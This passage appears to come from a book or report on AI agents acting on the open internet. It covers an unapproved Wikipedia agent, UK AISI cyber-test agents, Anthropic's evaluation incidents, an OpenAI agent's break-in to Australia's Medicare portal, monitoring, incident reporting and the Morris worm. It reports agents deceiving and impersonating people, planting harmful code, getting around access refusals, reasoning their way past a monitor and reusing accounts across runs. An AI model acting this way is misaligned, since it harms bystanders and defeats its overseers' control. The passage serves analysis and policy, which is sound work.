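TomWikiAssist's defence was that its edits were accurate and cited real sources, and that the editor who first warned it had not checked them. Many people will have some sympathy with this, because readers want an encyclopedia to be correct and complete, and a true sentence is no worse if a model wrote it. If the article on Long Bets was good, deleting it because of its author seems to put the editors' feelings ahead of the readers' needs.

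The bot policy quotes an editor called Headbomb, who compares approval to a driving licence. Someone who drives without one can get into trouble even if they drive well. The comparison works because without licences, the police would have to watch every driver closely to find the bad ones, and they could punish bad driving only after somebody had been hurt.

Judging edits on their merits takes similar effort. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new Wikipedia editors, checked 3,078 articles from its programmes for AI writing. Software flagged 178 of them, about 6%, and half of the organisation's staff spent a month reviewing those. Wiki Education had trained the people who wrote these articles and could contact them. Checking whether a source supports a sentence means reading the source, which takes far longer than a model takes to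 write the sentence. Wikipedia's page on large language models refers to an "informal social contract" under which editors put real effort into their contributions so that others needn't clean up after them. An operator who doesn't read the agent's edits leaves that work to other editors.

The articles' accuracy was also less certain than the agent claimed. Another editor pointed out citation errors in one article, which the agent then had to correct, and Jacobs thought some of the articles were odd. They may have been mostly fine, as the agent said, but nobody seems to have checked all of them, and the agent's operator could not confirm the claim.

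The case for requiring approval would be weaker if a program could reliably tell whether sources support the sentences that cite them. Wikipedia could run every edit through it, and who wrote the edit would matter much less. Editors would still have to judge whether a subject deserves an article and whether the article is fair, which is harder to automate. It would also be reasonable to expect the agent's operator to run the program before submitting edits.

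A different objection is that the current approval process amounts to a ban. An applicant has to state exactly what the bot will do, so an agent told to "write about whatever interests you" could never be approved. The policy says unsupervised bots generally shouldn't even correct spelling, because too many cases depend on context. A trial would also be weaker evidence for an agent than for a script, because an agent that writes well about Long Bets may write badly about a living politician.

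This is an argument for giving agents narrower tasks. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales would not let AI edit the site directly but thinks agents could alert editors to obscure news they would otherwise miss, according to AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*. An agent could apply to do that, with a weekly cap on its suggestions. People who know what belongs in an encyclopedia could have looked at Jacobs's list of missing subjects and ignored it if it was no good. Reviewing a suggestion still takes some of their time, but much less than reviewing an article.

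Requiring approval does not stop an operator who is determined to hide, as HermeneuticMind's was. But it lets administrators block an unapproved agent as soon as they identify it, without first having to prove that its edits are bad, and it leaves an operator like Jacobs with no excuse for not having asked. It is a separate dispute whether a host may also turn away an agent that is only acting for one of the host's own users, such as a gym member booking a class.

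## The UK AI Security Institute's tests on the live internet

In July 2026, some agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had put online for a cyber-security exercise began deceiving strangers. AISI is a government research body that looks for dangerous abilities in advanced models. Its professional testers were not watching the agents, just as Bryan Jacobs had stopped following his agent closely after its first few edits to Wikipedia.

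### The exercise

AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week after the discovery, describes an exercise comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI builds them to learn how far a model could take a real attack. The exercise used seven models and 122 runs, of which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did 43 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did 35.

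The institute gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity, to measure the models without them. Both choices were common among testers at the time.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two, both in one run, by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from a single Mythos 5 agent, which was active for 34 hours according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent searched the internet for anything connected with its task and found a software project whose name happened to match a word in the exercise. The project had no connection to AISI, but the agent wrongly concluded that it could reach the simulated network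 through the software, and proposed a change containing harmful code. When a member of the public warned that the code was dangerous, the agent denied it and posed as somebody else to vouch for itself. It also contacted people directly under false names.

The project's maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. But it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and only because people were vigilant. On Wikipedia, a harmful edit would have gone live before anyone could refuse it.

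AISI could not say at first whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) rebuilt the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An honest mistake therefore explains only part of its behaviour. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the worst.

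### Three days without a monitor

The agents' activity ran from 25 to 28 July, and AISI did not monitor their actions in real time. Its security team had general monitoring, which looks for unusual traffic on the institute's network. On the morning of 28 July, this monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The testers began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the proposed change. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

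The response was quick, but the alarm may have come three days late. It was also partly luck that the alarm came at all, because the agent had sent its traffic by a conspicuous route. An agent that deceived people through an ordinary connection might have continued until the exercise ended.

Afterwards AISI told GitHub, helped remove what the agents had left there, and notified the users the agents had interacted with. Shambaugh, by contrast, had to publicly ask MJ Rathbun's operator to come forward.

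AISI also made mistakes before the runs began. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not finish the task without going beyond its scope. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents with correct instructions did the same in other runs. The agents also had no instructions to leave outsiders alone. AISI writes that such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as people intend.

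### How often to expect it

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If each run independently had that chance of going wrong, a tester who did 12 runs would have about a 64% chance of at least one going wrong (1 − 0.918^12).

The 64% chance of at least one incident in twelve runs is a useful warning against deciding that an agent is safe after five runs with nothing odd. It is a poor estimate, though, because it pools seven models that behaved differently. Mythos 5 had incidents in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while the other five models had none in 44 runs combined. At those rates, the chance of at least one incident in twelve runs is 94% for Mythos 5 and 29% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

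The split between the two models isn't a fair comparison either because, as The Hacker News points out, AISI has not shown that it tested them under matching conditions. Replays provide better evidence. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the incident many times from a particular point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13%. This is a large difference between models, but the replays start from a situation that most runs never reach, so 83% is not the attack rate in ordinary use.

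The assumption that runs are independent is just as doubtful. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One run that went wrong therefore made others more likely to go wrong. Runs that share a faulty prompt may also fail together. In the extreme case, where runs come in batches of 12 that either all go wrong or all go well, an 8.2% rate gives each batch an 8.2% chance of trouble, compared with 64% if the runs were independent. But a bad batch would then produce 12 events, which are harder to contain than one.

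### Anthropic's 141,006 runs

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic searched its records for similar incidents. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations.

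Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding with the outside partner that built the tests. In one incident Claude took login details from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another it put harmful software online, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. An operator therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as a sign that its agent has acted properly.

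Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, which makes AISI's rate roughly 1,900 times as high. The comparison means very little, however:

- All of AISI's agents were online, and it had told them nothing to the contrary. Anthropic counted every run where access was possible, and many of those agents probably had no working connection or never tried one.
- Anthropic counted successful break-ins, whereas AISI counted attempts, and its most serious ones failed. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's total might be zero.
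- The models and tasks differed, and AISI's exercise gave more than a third of its runs to the model that behaved worst.
- Anthropic's search was incomplete.

Anthropic admitted the last of these in September. Its first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, extending the search far beyond its cyber tests. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

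Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. By September, it thought its models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been reckless. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

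### The institute's three lessons

The first change AISI promised was to require testers to justify giving an agent internet access, rather than allow it by default. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Restricting access is the most dependable of its lessons, because an agent that can't reach strangers can't harm them, regardless of the model or whether anyone is watching.

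These limits make the tests somewhat less realistic, since an agent that can't fetch a tool may look less capable than it is. Testers could partly fix this by copying common tools onto the machine beforehand. A list of permitted websites would not be enough, because an agent can use GitHub both to download tools and to post where people will see it. The controls would have to allow the downloads and block the posts. Many private operators could apply the same rule, since an agent researching a subject needs to read many websites but usually doesn't need to write on any of them.

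AISI's second lesson was to monitor evaluations as they run. Its third was to assume, when designing each test, that a capable agent may try to go beyond what it is allowed to do, and to limit in advance what it could do. The institute is also adding checks that every task can be solved within the rules.

Anthropic reached similar conclusions. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what it now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. They should confirm that the task is solvable, state what is out of bounds, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the test ("You do not have internet access"). If such a claim is false, it gives the agent a reason to treat real websites as simulated.

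Clear instructions help more with some models than with others. When Anthropic replayed the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) accordingly warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also advises them to rehearse an emergency shutdown, which few private operators are likely to have done.

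AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and took about two months to put these precautions in place. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its work.

### Watching live or reading the log

AISI recorded everything its agents did, but the records didn't help the maintainer until somebody looked at them. Anthropic had a similar problem because it had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts after its tests. It has now built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

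Storing logs costs less than running a live monitor, which has to examine what the agent is doing all the time. A person can't do the monitoring, because watching that one 34-hour run would have taken more than four working days. But logs are only useful if someone eventually reads them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI scanned around 40,000 old transcripts, with close to four million messages, to see whether it had missed anything similar. Log reviewers can reduce this work, as Anthropic did when it passed only 2% of its transcripts to the second stage.

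Live monitoring also interrupts harmless work. If a monitor had checked those four million messages as they appeared and raised one false alarm per 10,000, it would have wrongly stopped about 400 of the 40,000 runs. A tester can repeat those runs, but a company's customers would notice the interruptions.

The biggest weakness of logs is delay. Anthropic found its April incident in late July and its January incident in August. AISI needed only three days, but its staff checked the logs because of a network alarm. Without an alarm, the delay depends on how often somebody looks. An operator who reads the log every evening can still discover an incident most of a day late, and MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh within about two hours of submitting its code.

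A live monitor can block the first harmful message, whereas a log can only help prevent later ones. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*) that detection after the fact "will not be enough". But an operator with a live monitor should still keep a log, because the monitor only stops what it recognises. Logs let people search again once they know what to look for, which is how AISI checked its other 121 runs and how Anthropic found people to notify.

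An agent can also mislead the monitor watching it. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on known incidents, the live ones reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. Monitors should therefore give more weight to what an agent does than to its explanation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, so the good results may not last.

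Most private operators don't need to monitor everything. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home could have a second model check only the actions that reach other people, such as emails, posts, edits and bookings, and just log the rest. That costs much less than checking every step, and those actions account for nearly all the harm to bystanders in the cases so far.

### A test can be a release

AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox. The agents had permission to be online, and AISI's own systems were never under attack. This is reassuring for the institute, but the maintainer received the same harmful code as if an agent had escaped. Willison says the institute "accidentally attacked other companies". AISI was the operator, GitHub was a host, and the maintainer was a bystander, like Shambaugh.

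Testing an agent amounts to releasing it once it can write to strangers, even if the developer has not yet sold the underlying model to anyone. In one respect, such a test is riskier than most releases, because the testers have removed the filters and set a task that rewards breaking in. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes the wider problem that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

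Because the filters were off, the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary person's agent would do this. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, and Anthropic reports that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what Claude did in Anthropic's own tests. However, Anthropic also supplies Mythos 5 without the filters to invited organisations that do defensive security work, and it says it is preparing similar precautions for them.

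AISI has a better excuse than Sage or Jacobs. It was looking for dangerous behaviour so that others could prepare for it, and it found some. If every test had to meet the standards for a public release, testers might run fewer, and dangerous models might reach the public with less scrutiny. This is a reason to run the tests, but they don't need to involve strangers. Järviniemi and colleagues later saw Mythos 5 attempt the same kind of attack in a simulation, where no real maintainer had to catch it.

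A simulation is weaker evidence in one way, because a model that says "this is only a test" may be right. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat harmful behaviour in such cases as important evidence, since Mythos 5 reasoned the same way when real people were involved.

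## OpenAI's agent and the Australian Medicare portal: telling those affected

AISI's agents ran for three days before anyone noticed, and the institute then told the people the agents had dealt with. Five weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website. OpenAI took almost three months to tell the government, and much of the criticism since has been about that delay.

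### A question about skin medicines

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's later statement. The model was supposed to use published statistics to answer research questions of the kind a user might ask. One task was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

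According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. It then turned to a website run by another agency, Services Australia, with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The site refused some of its requests, and the agent found an unauthorised way in. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer".

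The OpenAI agent was working on a question that a health journalist might ask, whereas AISI's agents had been in a hacking exercise. This suggests that this kind of behaviour is not confined to such tests.

The government and OpenAI agree that the agent reached files that were not public and left files of its own on the server. OpenAI says the agent also ran commands and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. Neither has found evidence that it obtained any patient's records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the portal holds only aggregated data, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. Albanese reported no sign of a wider compromise of Services Australia's network.

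OpenAI's agents also retrieved system settings and logs from a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and survey totals from a health reporting system in Victoria. Marles at first described the contact with the other agencies as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But OpenAI's statement four days later included failed attempts to get around access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare. The company later added a fifth service to its account, a database of past bushfires, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*.

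### Ninety-seven days

Most reports, including TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*, put the delay between the break-in and OpenAI's notice at 84 days. That is the number of days from 18 June, the American date of the break-in, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. In Canberra the break-in happened before dawn on 19 June, so the interval was just under 83 days. The table uses Australian dates.

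| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
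| 17 September | Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, learns of it | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

Many of these dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and texts, summarised by Information Age, that Gallagher tabled in parliament on 23 November. Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* gives the date for Gallagher herself, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives the date of the first request for details. Both draw on the Guardian's reporting. TechRadar reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while OpenAI gives only "mid-August".

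OpenAI therefore went 54 days without knowing what its agent had done, and then knew for about 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. It found the incident only because the July intrusion at Hugging Face prompted it to review earlier runs. Information Age reports that the review covered "billions" of runs.

The government took another 14 days to tell the public. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency did not ask for details for 12 days. The government's own systems had not detected the break-in. The tabled messages show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

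### What the government objected to

Albanese complained about the delay and about the channel, "an email sent to just the public mailbox". Members of the public use that address to send tips about security flaws. OpenAI had better channels available. According to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in person on 1 September, about three weeks after the company found the breach, and did not mention it.

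OpenAI said it had wanted to give each agency a detailed account after finishing its investigation, but conceded that it should have shared early findings. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised again on 6 October to a parliamentary inquiry on AI. He said OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)).

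The wording of the email probably slowed the response too. OpenAI wrote that it was notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability" and recommended that the responsible team investigate. Someone skimming an inbox full of tips could easily take this for a routine report of a software flaw. The agency's security chief passed it on to colleagues as "a potential vulnerability", and his staff began by checking that the flaw existed. The email went on to describe what the model had done, but staff would have been less likely to leave it over a weekend if it had opened with a line such as "Our AI agent broke into your server in June".

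Kwon told the inquiry that he didn't think AI had been used to write the email but would check. HotNews.ro, relaying the Guardian, reports that OpenAI's legal and security staff had used AI to write parts of it, although people reviewed and sent it. The use of AI matters less than it may seem, since a person could have written the same five paragraphs.

The email's content was a more serious problem. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed personal information or credentials. Less than three weeks later, it publicly listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between or counted different things as credentials. Either way, an agency that relied on the email would have had no reason to change its passwords.

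### Who finds out first

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It announced in July that an autonomous agent had attacked it in a way "different from anything we had handled before", and that its own AI had helped to detect the attack, though it did not yet know which model was responsible (Scientific American). OpenAI admitted the following Tuesday that the agent was its own, and Altman called the attack "a significant security incident" (Newsday). People familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI had not noticed the break-in until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been told (iTnews, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). About a week after its admission, OpenAI disclosed that the same agent had used exposed credentials to get into accounts at four other services (eSecurity Planet, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures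 Show*, 2026).

Engadget reports that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, identified two earlier incidents involving OpenAI's agents that the company had not made public. On 25 and 26 May, an agent looking for photographs of a historic tuberculosis centre tried to break into a digital library at the University of New Mexico. When it failed, it flooded the university's server with requests. On 28 May, another agent probed Data USA, a site that charts public statistics, after a data query failed. OpenAI says it had already contacted both organisations.

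The last of these attempts came three weeks before the Medicare break-in, and the agents had the same sort of task. If OpenAI had read those logs within three weeks, it would have known that agents with research questions sometimes attack websites that refuse them, and it could have cut off their internet access before 18 June. It has since cut off that access, and the agents in these research environments now see only stored copies of web pages. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare activity and alerted staff.

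Nobody outside the companies knows how many such incidents there have been. Albanese spoke of dozens of cases worldwide, and FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* lists sites belonging to the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission among those that agents have entered. Reuters reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems. The number of known incidents depends heavily on how hard each company looks. A company that searches billions of old runs will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and will look worse for it, so a norm of telling people about incidents does little unless companies are also expected to look for them.

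### Whom to tell, and how soon

The host should be told first, because only the host can close the weakness, change the passwords and see what happened on its side. Services Australia's staff confirmed the flaw on the second working day after they began checking. OpenAI could not properly have confirmed it, because testing another organisation's server without permission would have been a second intrusion.

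The host should hear about failed attempts as well. OpenAI told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, but it did not tell the crime statistics bureau until 18 September or the Institute of Health and Welfare until 24 September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. The institute had been the agent's first target on the morning of the incident. OpenAI believed the attempts there had failed and the downloaded material was public, but it could see only its agent's side of the exchange. In the Victorian case, it admitted that it did not know whether the information should have been accessible, which the Victorian agency could have told it.

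Operators need a threshold for reporting, or hosts would receive more notices than they could handle. An agent that requests a page, is refused and gives up has done nothing worth reporting. An operator should notify those affected when its agent has tried to get around a refusal, taken or changed something without permission, or deceived or harmed a person.

A day is a reasonable limit for sending the first notice, counted from when someone has checked the log and thinks the incident probably happened. If OpenAI had written on 13 August and Services Australia had moved as quickly as it later did, the agency would have confirmed the weakness by 18 August instead of 15 September. During those four weeks, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it. Hosts also often delete old server logs, so evidence that the operator doesn't have may be lost with each week of delay.

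Only monitoring or regular reading of logs can shorten the 54 days before discovery. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't affect that period.

After telling the host, the operator should tell any bystanders whose information or property the agent affected, usually through the host, which knows how to reach them. If the host is a public body or runs an essential service, the operator should also notify the national cyber-security agency. In Australia, the Signals Directorate would then have learned of the break-in five days sooner, because it heard only when Services Australia passed the notice on. The operator can wait to tell the public until the host has fixed the weakness, but not indefinitely, since a host may prefer that nobody hears of it.

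### Where to send it and what to include

Organisations have sent important notices to the wrong place before. In September 2025 the telephone company Optus notified the Australian government of an outage in the emergency-call service by emailing an old mailbox that nobody was reading, and the officials responsible did not learn of the outage for more than 24 hours. One of them explains in iTnews' *Optus used wrong email address to first notify gov* that "notification occurs when it is given to the right recipient".

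OpenAI's case is a little different, because Services Australia did read the mailbox and had set it up for outsiders reporting security problems. An independent researcher would have done nothing wrong by using it, but OpenAI was responsible for the break-in and should have kept trying until a named person replied. That means writing to the published security address, telephoning if nobody answers within a day, and contacting someone senior if that fails. OpenAI can certainly reach senior people, since its chief executive meets the deputy prime minister.

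The first notice needs to tell the host when the agent was there, which accounts or internet addresses it used, what it read, changed or left behind, whether the weakness is probably still open, and what the operator hasn't checked yet. "We have not finished checking whether it took credentials, so please change them" is more useful than "we found no evidence", and it would have stayed true whatever OpenAI found later. The operator should keep the full log and offer it, as OpenAI did.

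Private operators can do all this in a few lines. Andrew's agent cancelled a stranger's place in a gym class. He could have written to the gym that his AI agent had removed the first person on the waiting list that day, that he had not asked it to, and that he would like them to have the place back. He could have done this in two minutes, without an investigation. The gym could then have restored the booking and learned that its software let one member cancel another's place.

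### Why existing deadlines do not fit

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation sets the best-known deadline for reporting a breach. An organisation must tell its data-protection authority about a breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anybody's rights at risk.

This rule would not have helped even if it had applied in Australia, because as far as anyone knows, the agent took no personal data. The duty also falls on the organisation responsible for the data, which was Services Australia, and its 72 hours could not have started before its staff opened the email on 11 September. OpenAI had known for a month by then, but it was in the position of the intruder. The people who drafted such laws had criminals in mind, and didn't expect them to report their own break-ins. Unlike a criminal, an agent's operator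 may not have meant to break in, and it has a detailed record of what happened. If the agent had brought patients' records back to OpenAI, the company might have had its own duties as a holder of that data.

The EU's NIS2 Directive, a cyber-security law for sectors such as energy and health, sets a more suitable timetable. It requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. It too puts the duty on the organisation whose services were affected, but the staged timetable could work just as well for an operator. The operator could send a few lines at once and, when it was ready, the detailed account that OpenAI wanted to prepare.

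### The case for waiting

OpenAI had some reason to check before writing to those affected, because software that searches old runs produces an enormous number of false leads. In Anthropic's search of its own transcripts, the first stage flagged more than two million leads for every serious incident the company found. If Anthropic had written to a host about each one, hosts would soon have learned to ignore the notices.

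Nobody needs to send notices at that stage, though. OpenAI's security team had already written up the Medicare incident by 12 August, so the question is how sure an operator must be after a person has looked. Suppose a third of the notices sent after such a review are mistaken, and a host needs a day to check each one. The host then wastes half a day, on average, for every real incident it learns about. That is little time to lose if it closes a hole in a government server four weeks sooner. It is a lot for a volunteer who runs a website alone, and in that case the operator should do more of the checking before writing, or offer to help.

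Publicly announcing a weakness can also tell attackers where to look, which is a good reason to wait until the host has repaired it. Security researchers commonly tell a system's owner first and the public later. The risk of attack doesn't justify withholding the information from the owner. The weakness in the portal existed the whole time OpenAI was investigating, and the delay did not protect the portal's users.

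Early notices will also contain mistakes, but marking them as preliminary deals with that well enough. A harder problem is that a company's lawyers may not want it to admit in writing to something that might be a crime. This helps explain why companies may not follow a voluntary norm after a serious incident. Legislators could reduce the lawyers' concern by counting a prompt report in the company's favour.

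### From discretion to duty

Albanese announced a taskforce on 24 September, led by his department, to review how the government handles such incidents, and referred the breach to the parliamentary inquiry. OpenAI promised a separate group of local experts, none of them its employees. That group is due to propose better reporting rules before the end of the year.

The government's review produced 18 recommendations, and ministers accepted all of them on 10 November. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays the Guardian, one was to consider requiring AI companies to report misbehaving models and cyber incidents within a set time. Albanese went further and told journalists that reporting will be mandatory, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce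 the legislation in 2027, with a new regulator that can impose penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that for now they decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

A law of this kind would fill the gap that the Medicare case exposed if it required companies to tell the host as well as the government. If companies report only to a regulator, a university library in New Mexico may still never hear from them. The deadline should also be counted from when a company could reasonably have found the incident, so that companies that don't read their logs still have to report.

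The planned duty falls on AI companies, so it would probably not cover someone running OpenClaw at home. There are too many such operators for a regulator to monitor, and most of what their agents do to strangers is too minor for an official report. For these operators, telling the people affected will have to remain a norm, which hosts can support by publishing a contact address that someone checks.

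## The Morris worm and other technologies with risky release

People were releasing risky things into shared spaces long before AI agents existed. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program written by a student, spread across the internet and disabled computers at research centres across the United States. Since then, researchers have learned to scan the whole internet without causing much trouble. Biologists faced a similar problem with genetically altered organisms before 1988, and aviation authorities now face one with drones.

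### Useful tools that people can abuse

A dual-use technology has both good and harmful uses. The term first referred to goods with civilian and military uses, and now also covers software. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2024) write in *Ten Years of ZMap* that most security tools can help defenders but can also be misused by attackers. Their tool, ZMap, is a free program that surveys the internet. Security companies use it to find their clients' exposed computers, and between 2021 and 2023 criminals built it into two kinds of malicious software.

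OpenClaw can answer its owner's email, but it could also send fraudulent email to a thousand strangers. If MJ Rathbun's operator secretly ordered the attack on Shambaugh, the operator abused a useful tool.

Governments and companies usually respond to dual-use technology by controlling who gets it, for example with export licences or customer checks, and by refusing requests that look malicious. These measures screen for bad intent, so they would have done little in most of the agent cases. Binksmith wanted his agents to be kind, Jacobs wanted a more complete encyclopedia, and OpenAI wanted its model to answer a question about skin medicines. A better precedent for these cases is a harmful release by someone who was not trying to do damage.

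### One repeat visit in seven

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's opinion in his criminal appeal, he wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was. Tom's Hardware's *On this day in 1988 the Morris worm slithered out*, citing the FBI, reports that he wanted to gauge the size of the internet. Neither aim required damage, and Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* (1989), an analysis done at the University of Utah, found that the program deleted no files except its own and sent no passwords back to anyone.

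Morris wanted the worm to go unnoticed, so it had to use very little of each computer's time. One copy per computer was enough, and each new copy checked whether the computer already had one. But Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by making their computers falsely answer yes, so he had it install another copy every seventh time it got that answer. He expected the extra copies to disappear when people shut their computers down, which typically happened every week or two.

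Whether one in seven is a safe ratio depends on how often the worm revisits a computer. A computer revisited seven times a week gains one extra copy a week, which the next restart removes, while one revisited 140 times in an evening gains 20 copies.

The number of visits also grows, because every new copy makes its own. Suppose each copy makes seven visits an hour to already infected computers. On average it creates one more copy every hour, so the total doubles hourly and one copy becomes 32 in five hours. If Morris had chosen one in 700, the total would have grown by only about 5% in that time (1.01^5 ≈ 1.05).

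Seeley recorded how the worm affected the load on his department's main computer. Load is the average number of jobs waiting for the processor. It was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of night. A load of 5 slowed the computer noticeably, and a load over 20 slowed it drastically.

| Pacific time, 2 November | What happened | Load |
|---|---|---|
| 20:49 | The worm arrives | |
| 21:21 | | 5 |
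| 21:41 | | 7 |
| 22:01 | | 16 |
| 22:06 | The computer reaches its limit of 100 running programs and is unusable | |
| 22:20 | An administrator kills every copy | |
| 22:41 | The worm has come back | 27 |
| 22:49 | The administrator shuts the computer down | |
| 23:21 | The worm has come back again, although he keeps killing copies | 37 |

The worm made the computer unusable after 77 minutes. After the clean-up, the load passed 20 within 21 minutes, probably because the worm was by then also running on neighbouring computers. Morris's second safeguard failed for the same reason. Restarting a computer removed the worm for only a few minutes.

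The worm's code had other mistakes besides the ratio. In Seeley's reading, one new copy in seven skipped the check for other copies and never had to quit. When the other copies met, they chose at random which would quit, but the one chosen could do a lot more work before it stopped. New copies also had no record of where earlier ones had been, so they kept going back to the same computers.

Seeley suggested simulating these rules to find out what Morris had intended. Morris could have done this himself before the release, or run the worm for an evening on a few computers with no outside connection. He could also have set a limit that did not require him to guess how other people's computers would behave, such as an expiry date for every copy. Operators of agents make the same mistake when they give an instruction with no upper limit. An agent told to "keep trying until someone says yes" does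 no harm if the first band agrees, but it will bother 300 musicians if nobody does.

### A warning that arrived too late

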